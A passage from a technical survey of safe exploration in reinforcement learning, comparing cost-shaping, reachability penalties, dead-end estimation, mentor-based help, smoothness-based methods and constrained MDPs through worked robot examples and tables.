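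Kolobov and colleagues proved that the two approaches choose the same policies once K is above some finite threshold, which is 120 in the example. At or below the threshold, a lowest-cost policy can have an arbitrarily small chance of reaching the goal. They know of no principled way to choose K, but think that a sufficient value is usually easy to guess. In their experiments on six exploding-blocks problems and 15 driving problems, K = 500 always gave a policy that was best by both standards. Planning with this penalty was also at least ten times faster than the two-stage method.

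All this assumes the planner already has the 5% figure. An agent on a real floor can't estimate it by counting falls, because it can't leave the trap after the first one.

### GOSPRL-L and the reset action

GOSPRL-L is Tarbouriech and colleagues' variant for environments where some states are too hard to reach. It takes an extra input, L, which is the largest expected number of steps the designer will accept for reaching a state.

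GOSPRL-L explores exactly as GOSPRL does but keeps track of the total time. While it is working on its j-th sample, its budget is about

α(jL + L^{3/2}S²A)

steps, where α is a constant from the original theorem. (The appendix also multiplies the second term by j, probably by mistake, since the stated bound wouldn't follow.) If the agent exceeds the budget, the algorithm concludes that none of the states it still needs to sample meets the threshold, and it stops the whole run. It doesn't drop one difficult state and continue with the rest. The total time is of the order Õ(BL + L^{3/2}S²A), so L takes the place of the diameter.

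This works well when one of the nine cells is locked, so the robot can never enter it but can move freely among the others. If L is at least the diameter of this open part, GOSPRL-L samples the open part and then stops trying to reach the locked cell.

A stairwell is different because the robot can enter it. The guarantee covers only states that the agent can reach within L expected steps from *every* state it might get to, including the bottom of the stairwell. Because the robot cannot leave the stairwell, the guarantee can cover only that cell on the nine-cell floor, and GOSPRL-L could satisfy it without collecting any samples elsewhere. The budget limits how long the robot keeps trying once it is stuck, to about 3,600 steps times α for the first sample when L = 5, but it doesn't keep the robot out of the stairwell.

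Tarbouriech and colleagues acknowledge that states where the agent gets stuck could disrupt learning. They therefore assume a reset action, which returns the agent to its starting state from anywhere in one step. Every state within L − 1 expected steps of the start is then covered, because the agent can reset and travel there.

With a reset, the stairwell is no longer an absorbing trap, and cost-shaping works again. The designer can set the reset's cost to reflect what it takes to rescue the robot. In the two-route example, a fall costs the reset plus a new trip. The safe route has the lower expected cost once the reset costs more than 110 steps. This threshold is lower than the 120 for giving up because the new trip adds 10. Resets are easy in a simulator, but on a real floor somebody has to carry the robot back upstairs, and the robot may no longer work.

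### Keeping a way back

Without a reset, the agent has to avoid places it can't return from. Moldovan and Abbeel make this a constraint on exploration. The agent has a home state s₀ and may be recalled at a random time T, and by then it will be in some state S_T. An exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy π_r for which

E[ probability of reaching s₀ from S_T under π_r ] ≥ δ.

The average is over both the agent's random path and the possible maps of the environment, with each map weighted by the probability the agent assigns to it. Among the δ-safe policies, the agent chooses the one that collects the most exploration bonus.

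Moldovan and Abbeel considered a simpler approach, in which the designer bars the agent from a fixed set of unsafe states or actions. They rejected it because safety also depends on how often the agent visits a state. Suppose a footbridge collapses on 1% of crossings. An agent that crosses once and comes back has a 98% chance of surviving, but one that crosses 100 times has only a 37% chance. This objection applies less strongly to costs, since the agent incurs one at every crossing. But a planner that minimises the cost of each trip separately can still cross a hundred times, because nothing limits the total risk.

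They also show that an agent can't judge safety from an average of the possible maps. Suppose a room's door either always opens from the inside or never does, with equal probability. On the average map, the door opens on half of all tries, so a robot that keeps pushing is certain to get out. In reality, the robot has a 50% chance of being stuck there forever. The agent also needs a single return policy that works on every possible map. A separate way back on each map isn't enough if the exit is on the left in one and on the right in another, and a wrong turn is fatal.

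Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no fast method is likely to solve every case exactly. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore plan with the average map but subtract 2p(1 − p) for each move that works with probability p, an amount that is zero when the agent is sure of the outcome. The resulting estimate never overstates the chance of return. The planner first computes the best return policy and then the best exploration policy whose estimated chance of return is at least δ.

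The method is cautious. In one gridworld, moving east had an 80% chance of leaving a way back, but the algorithm treated the 20% risk as 40%. It moved east when δ, the required probability of a way back, was 0.6 or less. It would have ruled out the move at 0.7, even though the true probability of 0.8 met that requirement.

These gridworlds had cells with heights from 1 to 5. The agent could drop down any cliff but climb only one level at a time, and it could see a cell's height only from a neighbouring cell. An ordinary explorer got stuck in pits, while the safe one uncovered the whole map. On random maps, the safety constraint increased the share that the agent explored.

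The larger test simulated a rover for 15,000 steps on real height data from a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of at most 5 degrees. Moldovan and Abbeel measured how much the rover reduced the entropy of its map, meaning its uncertainty about the heights.

| Required chance of return (δ) | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step |
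|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater, so a rover under even the strictest of these constraints learned more than twice as much. A rover that judged safety from the average map did as badly as the unconstrained one. With δ = 1, the rover could not explore, because some risk was always present.

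This is good evidence that the benefits of caution can outweigh its drawbacks where dead ends are common, although it comes from one stretch of terrain. Unlike the nine-cell robot, the rover began with a rough map from orbit and could measure heights from a distance, so it could recognise a crater before driving in. The algorithm, as written, also replans after every step and treats the rover's current position as the new home. Because the constraint applies to each plan separately, small risks can add up over a run.

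### A penalty for lost reachability

An agent can also look for irreversible changes by checking which states it can still reach. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) developed a measure based on this idea in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, to stop agents from doing needless damage while they carry out a task. The measure can penalise breaking a vase even if the designer never listed vases as things to protect, because the states in which that vase is intact become unreachable.

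They define the reachability R(x;y) of state y from state x as the highest average of γ^N that any policy can achieve, where N is the number of steps to get there. With γ = 1, it is simply the highest probability of ever arriving. The penalty compares the current state s_t with a baseline state s′_t:

d = (1/S) Σ max( R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0 ).

This is the average loss of reachability over all states s, and the agent's reward falls by β times it. With γ = 1 and the previous cell as the baseline, a robot that falls down the stairwell loses 8 of its 9 cells, so d is 0.89. If it dropped to a lower area of three connected cells, d would be 0.67. Driving through a puddle does not change d, because the robot can still reach every cell.

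Krakovna and colleagues object to safety rules based on returning to the start, including that of Moldovan and Abbeel. Such a rule forbids an agent from making an omelette, because the agent can't unbreak the eggs. Once the agent has broken one vase, the rule gives it no reason to spare any others. The rule also gives the agent a reason to stop people or other machines from changing the environment. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrate this last problem in a small simulated sushi restaurant, where a dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. An agent with the relative reachability penalty and the starting state as its baseline takes the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it, because eating it is irreversible.

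Their remedy is to change the baseline to what would have happened if the agent had done nothing on its last move. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to intervene. Over 20 runs, the relative reachability penalty with this baseline led to near-optimal behaviour in the restaurant and in two other gridworlds. In one of them, the agent had to move a box out of its way, and the shortest route pushed the box into a corner from which it couldn't be retrieved. With the relative reachability penalty, the agent took the longer route. A penalty based only on whether the agent could restore the baseline state was the same for both routes, so it didn't lead the agent to take the longer one.

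These objections are weaker when the task is to map an empty floor, because the robot is the only thing that moves and it doesn't need to break anything. Krakovna and colleagues accept that the older methods work under these conditions. A return constraint also sets a minimum chance of getting back, whereas a large enough reward can outweigh a penalty. If something at the bottom of the stairwell were worth 10 to the robot, β would have to exceed 11.25 to keep it out.

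The relative reachability penalty also does little to protect an agent during learning. In the experiments, the agent assumed that one state was unreachable from another until it had seen a path, so it couldn't tell a new cell with an easy way back from a stairwell. It learned the difference by trying both over thousands of episodes, restarting after each. For every penalty, Krakovna and colleagues also chose the β with the best score on a measure that included safety and was hidden from the agent. A designer with a real robot would have to choose β without that score.

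The paper that proposes the reachability measure lists three further problems with it. Computing reachability between all pairs of states is impractical beyond gridworlds. Doing nothing can be a poor baseline, since a car that does nothing on a winding road crashes. The measure also ignores rewards along the way, so a cell behind a puddle counts as fully reachable however much crossing the puddle damages the motor.

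### Limiting actions by their chance of a dead end

*Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) studies dead ends that make learning slow. Its term "dead end" means what we have called an irrecoverable state. The environment signals the failure, but not the moment when it became unavoidable.

The problem is worst when the agent must cross a long stretch of danger to reach the reward. This is called the bridge effect. Suppose a bridge is ten steps long, and at every step the agent can go forward or fall off the side. An agent that chooses at random gets across once in 1,024 attempts on average.

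Under their rule, called security, if an action leads to a dead end with probability p, an exploring agent may choose it with probability at most 1 − p. The agent doesn't know p, so it learns a separate value q(s,a), with a reward of −1 for failure, 0 for everything else and no discounting. This makes −q(s,a) the lowest probability of failure that the agent can achieve after the action. A dead end has a value of −1, so q(s,a) can't be higher than −p. Fatemi and colleagues' main theoretical result is that a policy satisfies the rule if it chooses each action with probability at most 1 + q(s,a). Once the agent on the bridge has learned that stepping sideways has a value of −1, it stops doing so and crosses every time.

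The rule is much weaker for small risks. It lets the agent take the short route, with its 5% chance of a dead end, on up to 95% of trips. At that rate, the agent would have about a 14% chance of never falling in 40 trips, compared with 13% without the rule. Security suits a game like Montezuma's Revenge, one of Fatemi and colleagues' test environments, where the agent can start again and the aim is to waste fewer attempts, but it isn't designed for a robot that can't recover from a fall.

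An agent also needs examples of failure before it can estimate the probability of failing, but these needn't be its own. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-Risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to intensive care, where an agent cannot experiment on patients, by learning from existing data. They used one value function for death and another for recovery, and flagged a state as a likely dead end when both values crossed their thresholds. The estimates can still be wrong. In a test gridworld where they stopped training early, the recovery values wrongly marked a safe corner as a dead end, and the thresholds missed some real dead ends.

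Estimates can also be too pessimistic because they assume the wrong future behaviour. Recovery RL, which Thomas and colleagues compared with their own method, judges a state by how often the agent's current task policy would fail from there. A car 30 metres from the barrier then looks doomed if that policy never brakes. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-ends Avoidance and Recovery*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) instead train a second policy only to avoid failure and judge the state by that policy's expected discounted cost. If actions have fixed outcomes and failure follows within H steps of entering a dead end, this cost is 0 in every safe state and at least γ^{H−1} in every dead end, so any threshold between these values separates the two exactly. Zhang and colleagues prove that their method lets the agent explore more states than Recovery RL without being less safe.

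The gap in cost between dead ends and safe states shrinks when failure comes late. With γ = 0.99, a dead end has a cost of at least 0.37 if failure follows within 100 steps. If failure can take up to 500 steps, the minimum is only 0.007, and a neural network's estimation error can easily hide the difference from 0. On a slippery floor, even the best policy has some chance of falling, so safe states no longer have a cost of exactly 0 and are not cleanly separated from dead ends.

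## Can an agent avoid a danger it has not yet met?

An agent that estimates its chance of failure needs examples of failure to learn from, but a robot on a real floor may not survive its first one. Cost-shaping has a simpler form of the same problem, because the designer can raise the cost of a state only after learning that it is dangerous. A model-free agent, which learns the value of its actions from their results without predicting where they lead, discovers a penalty in the task's rewards only by incurring it. SMBPO's learned model can predict a fall in advance, but only where its predictions hold beyond the data it was trained on.

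In GOSPRL, putting a high cost on every unvisited state has no effect on the states the agent still needs to sample, because those are goals and have zero cost. If the designer also sets the sampling requirements of unvisited states to zero, the agent avoids all of them, including the harmless ones.

### Two doors

A robot stands in a corridor with two identical closed doors. One leads to a room where it earns a reward of 1 at every step forever. The other leads to an open stairwell, where it earns nothing and can't get out. The robot also earns nothing in the corridor, and it can't return there after going through a door. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example, which it calls the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

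Let p be the probability that the robot ever goes through the left door and q the probability that it ever goes through the right one. Until it opens a door, it sees the same things wherever the stairwell is, so p and q can't depend on the stairwell's position.

| Position of the stairwell | Chance of finding the reward | Chance of falling |
|---|---|---|
| Behind the right door | p | q |
| Behind the left door | q | p |

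The robot is safe in both cases only if p = q = 0, and then it never finds the reward. It is sure to find the reward in both cases only if p = q = 1, which is impossible because it can go through only one door. The best it can guarantee is a 50% chance of the reward, with a 50% chance of falling.

More computation or a better learning algorithm wouldn't change this result. Cost-shaping wouldn't either, because the designer has no reason to give the doors different penalties. The robot needs some information about the doors before it opens one.

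### Why optimism makes it worse

Suppose the robot earns 0.9 per step in the corridor. An optimistic planner values each untried door at the highest possible reward, 1 per step, so it opens one immediately. The robot then earns 0.5 per step on average and ends up in the stairwell half the time. A planner that gave the two possibilities equal weight would value each door at 0.5 and stay in the corridor.

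Optimism works well in a communicating MDP because the agent can undo its mistakes. If the robot could walk out of the wrong room, it would lose a few steps, try the other door and earn 1 per step from then on. But optimism also leads the robot into the stairwell, which it cannot leave.

A pessimistic planner assumes the worst about anything untried, so it never opens a door, even if both doors lead to the better room. Several of the methods below therefore combine pessimism about safety with optimism about reward.

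### Agents that must try everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that this problem affects a very broad class of agents. (This Cohen is not the one whose regret bounds appeared earlier.) The theorem concerns asymptotic optimality, which requires only that an agent eventually does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. A robot at the bottom of the stairwell meets this standard, because no other policy would earn more from there.

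An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap between its expected future reward and the best achievable shrinks to zero with probability 1 in every environment that a computer could simulate. The theorem also assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", a course of action whose value approaches the maximum possible, so that it eventually earns nearly the highest reward at almost every step.

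Under these assumptions, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is accessible if the agent keeps getting recognisable opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability ε. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen, Catt and Hutter call the second outcome incapacitation, because a real-world agent would have to lose many of its abilities before it could no longer come to harm.

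The proof first shows that the agent must try everything again and again. Suppose a robot has driven along the edge of the stairwell at full speed 20 times and never does so again. A second world could match the real one until the 21st such drive and then give the highest reward forever. The robot's experience fits both worlds. In the second world, it keeps missing the highest reward, so it isn't asymptotically optimal there. Since the definition covers every computable world, the robot has to make the 21st drive, and by the same argument the 22nd.

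If each drive has even a 1% chance of ending in the stairwell, a robot that keeps driving forever is certain to fall eventually. Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result for agents that come close to optimal only on average over time.

An agent can avoid this outcome by giving up asymptotic optimality. In one of the paper's examples, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. There is a 50% chance that the second action never starts giving 1. With γ = 0.9, an agent that weights the possibilities by their probability should try the second action at the start, since this raises its expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If it tries again at step 100 and still gets nothing, the chance that the action will ever give a reward falls to about 1%. The expected value of another try would then be at most 0.46, so the agent stops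 exploring. It may miss a reward as a result, which asymptotic optimality doesn't allow.

The theorem has no time limit, so the destruction it predicts could come after a second or a million years. It also assumes that the agent considers every computable world possible. If the designer can rule out worlds where the 21st drive brings endless reward, the agent has no reason to make that drive.

One reply to the theorem is that an agent with a good model can still explore safely where it is unsure of the reward but confident that nothing will go permanently wrong, much as people try unfamiliar food without expecting it to be poisonous. This seems right, but it doesn't explain how the agent gets a model good enough to justify that confidence.

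### Inferring safety from nearby states

An agent can sometimes judge whether a state is safe before entering it, because neighbouring states tend to be alike. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) bases its SafeMDP algorithm on this idea. Each state has an unknown safety value, and the agent must visit only states whose value is above a threshold h. Moves are deterministic, and the agent knows where each one leads. It starts in a small set of states that the designer knows to be safe.

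The key assumption is that the safety value changes by at most L per unit of distance. If l(s′) is a lower limit on the value at a state s′ in the current safe set, and d(s,s′) is the distance to a new state s, the algorithm classes s as safe when

l(s′) − L·d(s,s′) ≥ h.

Suppose the threshold is 0, the value can change by at most L = 0.2 per cell, and the robot's measurements put the value of its own cell at 0.5 or more. The next cell's value is then at least 0.3 and the one after it at least 0.1, so both are safe. The third could be as low as −0.1, so the robot has to take measurements closer to it before entering. The limits come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and a margin of error for every state, even unvisited ones.

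To be cleared, a state must also be one move from the states already cleared and have a safe way back to them. Among the cleared states where a good result could clear somewhere new, the agent goes to the one it is least certain about. Turchetta and colleagues proved that, with high probability, SafeMDP explores everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy, without visiting an unsafe state. They demonstrated the algorithm with a simulated rover on digital terrain models.

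This guarantee holds only if L is large enough. Suppose ordinary cells have a value of 1 and a cell with a bare electric cable has a value of −1. Neighbouring cells can then differ by 2, so L must be at least 2 per cell. With that L, the robot could judge a new cell safe only from a neighbour with a value of at least 2. No cell has a value that high, so the robot never leaves its starting set. If the designer wrongly keeps L at 0.2, the robot measures a value of 1 beside the cable, concludes that the next cell must be at least 0.8, and drives onto it. SafeMDP therefore suits dangers that build up gradually, such as a slope that gets steeper.

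*Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, 2019) applies the smoothness assumption to the agent's moves, so the agent doesn't have to know where they lead. The same action taken from two nearby places must lead to two nearby places. Suppose a robot on a track has moved right from position 2 to 3 and from 2.8 to 3.7, and that two moves right never end farther apart than they started. A move right from 2.5 must then end within 0.5 of 3 and within 0.3 of 3.7, so it ends between 3.4 and 3.5. The move is safe if the robot can get back to its starting set from everywhere in that range.

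The result is certain, not just highly probable, as long as the smoothness limits are correct. Overestimating them keeps the robot safe but slows it down. Bıyık and colleagues consider the smoothness assumption mild and satisfied in most settings. The edge of a stairwell is an exception, because two starting points a centimetre apart can lead to different floors.

### Practising somewhere similar

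*Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2020) presents Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE), which lets an agent learn about a dangerous action by taking a similar one where mistakes do no harm. The paper's opening example is a tightrope walker who practises close to the ground before crossing between two towers. Unlike the two methods above, ASE allows for actions with random outcomes.

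Suppose the stairwell is in the middle of the bottom row of the nine-cell floor. To get round it, the robot has to cross the centre cell, just above the stairwell, and its wheels might slip sideways. It can test this in the top row, where a sideways slip only takes it to the centre cell. The designer gives the robot a table that matches the outcomes of the top-row move with those of the centre-cell move (here, "one cell down" with "one cell down") and a limit Δ on how much their probabilities can differ.

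The designer also has to provide a lower bound τ on the probability of every possible outcome. Without this bound, no number of successful tries could rule out a very rare slip. If τ is 0.1 and sideways slips are possible, the robot has less than a 1% chance of seeing none in 44 tries. If τ is 0.01, it needs 459 tries for the same confidence.

If the robot never slips sideways in the top row, the probability that it slips sideways beside the stairwell is at most Δ. Every possible outcome has probability at least τ, so if Δ is below τ, that slip is impossible. With Δ = 0.05 and τ = 0.1, practice can therefore rule out a sideways slip beside the stairwell. If Δ were 0.2, no amount of practice in the top row could rule it out.

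ASE plans an optimistic route to the reward but follows it only after showing that it is safe. Until then, the agent takes actions that would help establish whether the route is safe. Roderick and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the agent never takes a dangerous action and takes only a limited number of steps that are noticeably worse than the best safe policy.

A guarantee for the whole run is much stronger than one for each step, because small risks add up. In two small test environments, ASE was either safer or faster than existing methods, including some that Roderick and colleagues had modified to make them safe.

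An ASE agent must know from the start which actions do immediate harm. It learns of unknown routes to these dangers, such as a slip that leads to the stairwell. A SafeMDP agent instead knows where every move leads and learns which places are harmful. ASE also requires suitable practice moves for every part of the way back from each new state, which the designer may find hard to arrange.

### Learning what comes before a failure

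Intrinsic fear, a method that Zachary Lipton and colleagues proposed in 2016, assumes much less. The agent trains a second network on its past failures to predict the probability F(s) that a failure will follow state s within a set number of steps. It then subtracts λF(s) from its reward, where the designer chooses λ. If λ is 10 and the network predicts a 30% chance of failure, the agent loses 3 units of reward.

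This method resembles cost-shaping, except that the agent finds the dangerous states itself and the penalty becomes part of the task it learns. The method also applies the penalty earlier, so discounting reduces it less. It can reduce repeated failures in a simulator or a game, but it would not help a real robot at the top of a stairwell avoid its first fall.

Like Recovery RL, the method can make the agent avoid states it could still escape, because the network learns only from the agent's past behaviour.

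In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) also let the agent learn which states are irreversible, such as one where a robot arm has pushed an object off the table. The agent tries to avoid these states and asks a person for help when it enters one. In simulated control tasks, it needed less data and fewer interventions than existing methods. People don't have to watch the robot all the time, but the method works only if they can repair whatever went wrong.

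### Asking a mentor

If the robot could ask someone who knows the building, it could easily choose between the two doors. The difficulty is deciding when to ask, because an agent that asks at every step never learns to act on its own.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that faces a new situation at every step. It can act on its own or ask a mentor, who shows it what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities is the agent's chance of surviving the run. Its regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus its own. The aim is for both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as the run gets longer.

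In general, an agent that asks a mentor about a shrinking share of its steps cannot be guaranteed to avoid a danger it has not yet met. For any such algorithm, there are environments where a perfect mentor always survives and the agent almost certainly doesn't. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own correct action, so that asking about one section reveals nothing about the others.

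Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions. At least 90% of the sections never get a question, and the agent guesses wrong in about half of those, so it makes about 450,000 mistakes. The proof also limits how harmful a mistake can be. If we set that limit at a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and the average mistake has half that chance, the agent has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of surviving.

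The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that the agent could learn in a setting without catastrophes, and if advice about one situation carries over to similar ones. Plaut and colleagues call the second condition local generalisation. If the mentor's action is safe in one situation, using it in another at distance x changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L·x, where L is a constant. Their algorithm keeps a weighted list of policies the mentor might be following and asks the mentor questions at random to update the weights. It also asks whenever no advice from a similar situation supports the action it is about to take.

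The later paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this from survival to reward, in environments with infinitely many states, irreversible moves and no resets. The agent can lose reward by ending up in worse states than the mentor would, or by acting worse than the mentor in the states it reaches. They show that an algorithm that reliably avoids catastrophe limits both losses. In a run of T steps, the total loss is at most T + 1 times the regret for catastrophe. That regret shrinks as the run gets longer, so the average loss per step approaches zero.

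With n numbers describing each state, both the total loss of reward and the number of questions grow at most in proportion to

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

apart from constants and logarithms. If we ignore those, the share of steps on which the agent asks for help is:

| Numbers describing a state (n) | Share in a million steps | Share in a billion steps | Run length for a share of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 0.6% | 10⁸ |
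| 2 | 10% | 3.2% | 10¹² |
| 5 | 32% | 18% | 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 53% | 39% | 10⁴⁴ |

A robot that describes its state by its position on a floor (n = 2) would need the mentor's help on roughly one step in ten during a run of a million steps. If its state had ten numbers, which is still small for a robot with several joints, it would need help on more than half of the steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that when n is large, the bounds are barely better than asking for help at every step, and suggest that data collected in advance could improve them. They also say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it has to measure perfectly how similar two states are.

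The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so an agent with a careless mentor can be just as careless. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that can do better than its mentor. It never explores on its own, but hands control to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of handing over control approaches zero. In a simple environment with a weak mentor, it outperformed both the mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents. Mentee weighs every computable environment by its probability, so a real program can only approximate it.

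### Falling back on a safe policy

Engineers often have a cautious policy that works, perhaps from a simulator or from old data. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use such a policy as a fallback. Their algorithm, SOOPER, learns in episodes and has a budget d for the expected harm in each. Before every action, it adds the harm so far to a pessimistic estimate of the harm that would follow if the agent took the action and then switched to the cautious policy. If the total reaches d, the agent switches immediately.

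For example, a robot car with a budget of 10 may already have used 6. If the model predicts a further cost of 2 for a shortcut between two obstacles, and its uncertainty adds 1, the total is 9 and the car can go ahead. On an unfamiliar stretch of track, the uncertainty might add 3, which brings the total to 11, so the car takes the safe route. As the model improves, this addition shrinks and the car can use more shortcuts. (The real algorithm discounts later costs.)

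The agent plans its new behaviour in a learned simulation, where an episode ends as soon as the safe fallback policy would take over. The agent then receives a cautious estimate of the reward that policy would have earned from that point. If a plan earns 2 before the switch and the safe policy is estimated to earn another 4, the total is 6. The agent would choose a plan that earns 8 without a switch over this one, but not a plan that earns 5. The planner also adds a bonus for uncertain states to encourage exploration, while the decision to switch still uses a pessimistic estimate of harm.

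This is only partly cost-shaping. The uncertainty term discourages unfamiliar actions, as a larger penalty would. But the agent receives no separate penalty for using the fallback, and only loses whatever extra reward it could have earned without it. The switch enforces the budget directly, so safety doesn't depend on finding a large enough penalty.

An older algorithm, SAILR, is closer to cost-shaping. It also ends the episode when its backup policy takes over, but according to Wendl and colleagues, the designer has to choose the reward for this outcome by hand. They say another algorithm, ActSafe, guarantees safety too, but it begins by exploring without regard to reward and may perform poorly during that phase.

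Wendl and colleagues proved that SOOPER keeps the expected harm within the budget in every episode, with high probability, if the safe policy and the model's margins of error are sound. In five simulated tasks where the safe policy came from a simulator with slightly wrong physics, the highest harm they recorded during training stayed within the budget in every task. None of the three comparison methods, including SAILR, stayed within the budget in all five.

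They also trained a real remote-controlled car to drive to a target behind three tyres. Over five runs, the car stayed within its budget throughout training and ended with about twice the reward of the original policy. This is unusually direct evidence of safe learning on a physical machine, although it comes from one car and one course.

Harm can still occur when the agent stays within the budget, because the budget applies to the average over many runs and a single run can exceed it. SOOPER also needs a reset after each episode, and Wendl and colleagues leave learning without resets to future work.

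### What each method has to know

Cost-shaping requires the designer to mark the dangerous states before the agent starts exploring. The other methods require different information instead, which may be easier or harder to get.

| Method | What it needs in advance | What the agent can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-shaping | Which states are dangerous and roughly how long the detour is | Where moves lead |
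| SafeMDP | Where moves lead, a safe starting set, how quickly safety can change | Which states are dangerous |
| Bıyık and colleagues | A safe starting set, how quickly the results of moves can change | Where moves lead and which states have a way back |
| ASE | Which actions do immediate harm, a safe starting set, reliable analogies, the smallest possible probability | Which other actions lead to harm |
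| Intrinsic fear | How to recognise a failure, and a setting where failures are affordable | Which states tend to come before failures |
| Asking a mentor (Plaut and colleagues) | A competent mentor, the kinds of policy they might follow, a measure of similarity | When it can act alone |
| SOOPER | A safe policy, a harm budget, a model with sound margins of error | A better policy within the budget |

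Cost-shaping requires the least work for a puddle on a mapped floor, since the designer only has to mark one cell or have the agent mark it after a first visit. For an unmarked stairwell, the designer needs one of the methods that warn the agent before its first fall, which intrinsic fear does not do.

A mentor or SafeMDP could also identify the dangerous cells first, and the designer could then raise their cost for the rest of the exploration. A higher cost only discourages the agent from entering a cell, so for a stairwell it would be safer to remove the moves that lead there from the planner's choices.

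## When does a constraint work better than a penalty?

A designer using SOOPER sets a limit on harm, while one using a penalty decides how much reward to subtract for it. The choice matters most when a limited amount of harm is acceptable. If no harm is acceptable and a safe policy exists, a large enough penalty leads to the same policy as a limit of zero.

The standard model for a budget is the constrained MDP (CMDP). Besides the reward r(s,a), it has a harm signal h(s,a), which might be 1 for each step in the puddle and 0 everywhere else. (Most papers call h a cost, but it is separate from the planning costs in cost-shaping.) The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward,

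J_r(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ) ],

among the policies that keep expected harm within the budget d:

J_h(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ h(sₜ,aₜ) ] ≤ d.

Some versions count the total harm in an episode, or the average harm per step, instead of a discounted sum.

### A penalty that moves

Most methods combine the two requirements into one number, the Lagrangian:

L(π,λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_h(π) − d).

The Lagrange multiplier λ, which is zero or more, sets how much reward is subtracted for each unit of harm. For a fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so the policy that maximises L is the best policy for an ordinary MDP with reward r − λh. Using a fixed penalty is therefore the same as holding λ constant. With λ = 5, the robot loses 5 for each step in the puddle, as in the first example.

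An adaptive method changes λ after each round of experience:

λ ← max{ 0, λ + η(measured harm − d) },

where η is a step size. The penalty rises while the agent exceeds the budget and falls while it stays below. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) illustrates this with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and trips pay well, reckless driving may be worthwhile. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

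### Two routes and a budget

Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route, which earns a reward of 10 but has a 0.2 chance of a crash, or a safe, slow route, which earns 4. A crash only scratches the robot, so the designer accepts an average of up to 0.1 crashes per trip. If the robot takes the fast route on a fraction x of its trips, it averages a reward of 4 + 6x and 0.2x crashes per trip. It reaches the crash limit at x = 0.5, so the best policy takes each route half the time and earns an average of 7 per trip.

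With a penalty λ for each crash, the fast route is worth 10 − 0.2λ and the slow route is worth 4. The two are equal when λ is 30.

| Penalty | Value of fast route | Value of slow route | Best choice | Average reward before penalties | Crashes per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 4 | always fast | 10 | 0.2 |
| 29 | 4.2 | 4 | always fast | 10 | 0.2 |
| 30 | 4 | 4 | any mixture | 4 to 10 | 0 to 0.2 |
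| 31 | 3.8 | 4 | always slow | 4 | 0 |
| 100 | −10 | 4 | always slow | 4 | 0 |

No fixed penalty reliably leads to the equal mixture. At a penalty of exactly 30, the mixture is optimal, but so is always taking the fast route, which causes twice the permitted number of crashes.

An adaptive penalty can produce the mixture over time. Suppose the robot starts with λ = 0, uses a step size of 40 and measures the risk exactly. Each fast round is 0.1 over budget, so λ rises by 4. After eight fast rounds, λ is 32 and the robot switches to the slow route. That round is 0.1 under budget, so λ falls to 28 and the robot goes fast again. It keeps alternating, and its long-run averages approach a reward of 7 and a risk of 0.1. Because of the early fast rounds, the robot takes the fast route 54 times in the first 100 rounds and has 10.8 expected crashes instead of the 10 the budget allows.

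Cost-shaping has the same gap. In the detour example, the agent switches completely from the 4-step direct route to the 9-step detour once the trap's cost passes 6. If one trap visit every two trips were acceptable, the best plan would use each route half the time and average 6.5 steps, but no single trap cost reliably produces that plan.

The trap-state experiment of Tarbouriech and colleagues gives a rough idea of how many steps a budget of trap visits could save. A designer who could accept 20 trap visits, instead of the 4.7 at the higher cost, might use the lower cost on about 38% of the trips. Going by the averages, the agent would then need about 418 steps instead of 520.

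### Tasks that no fixed weighting can solve

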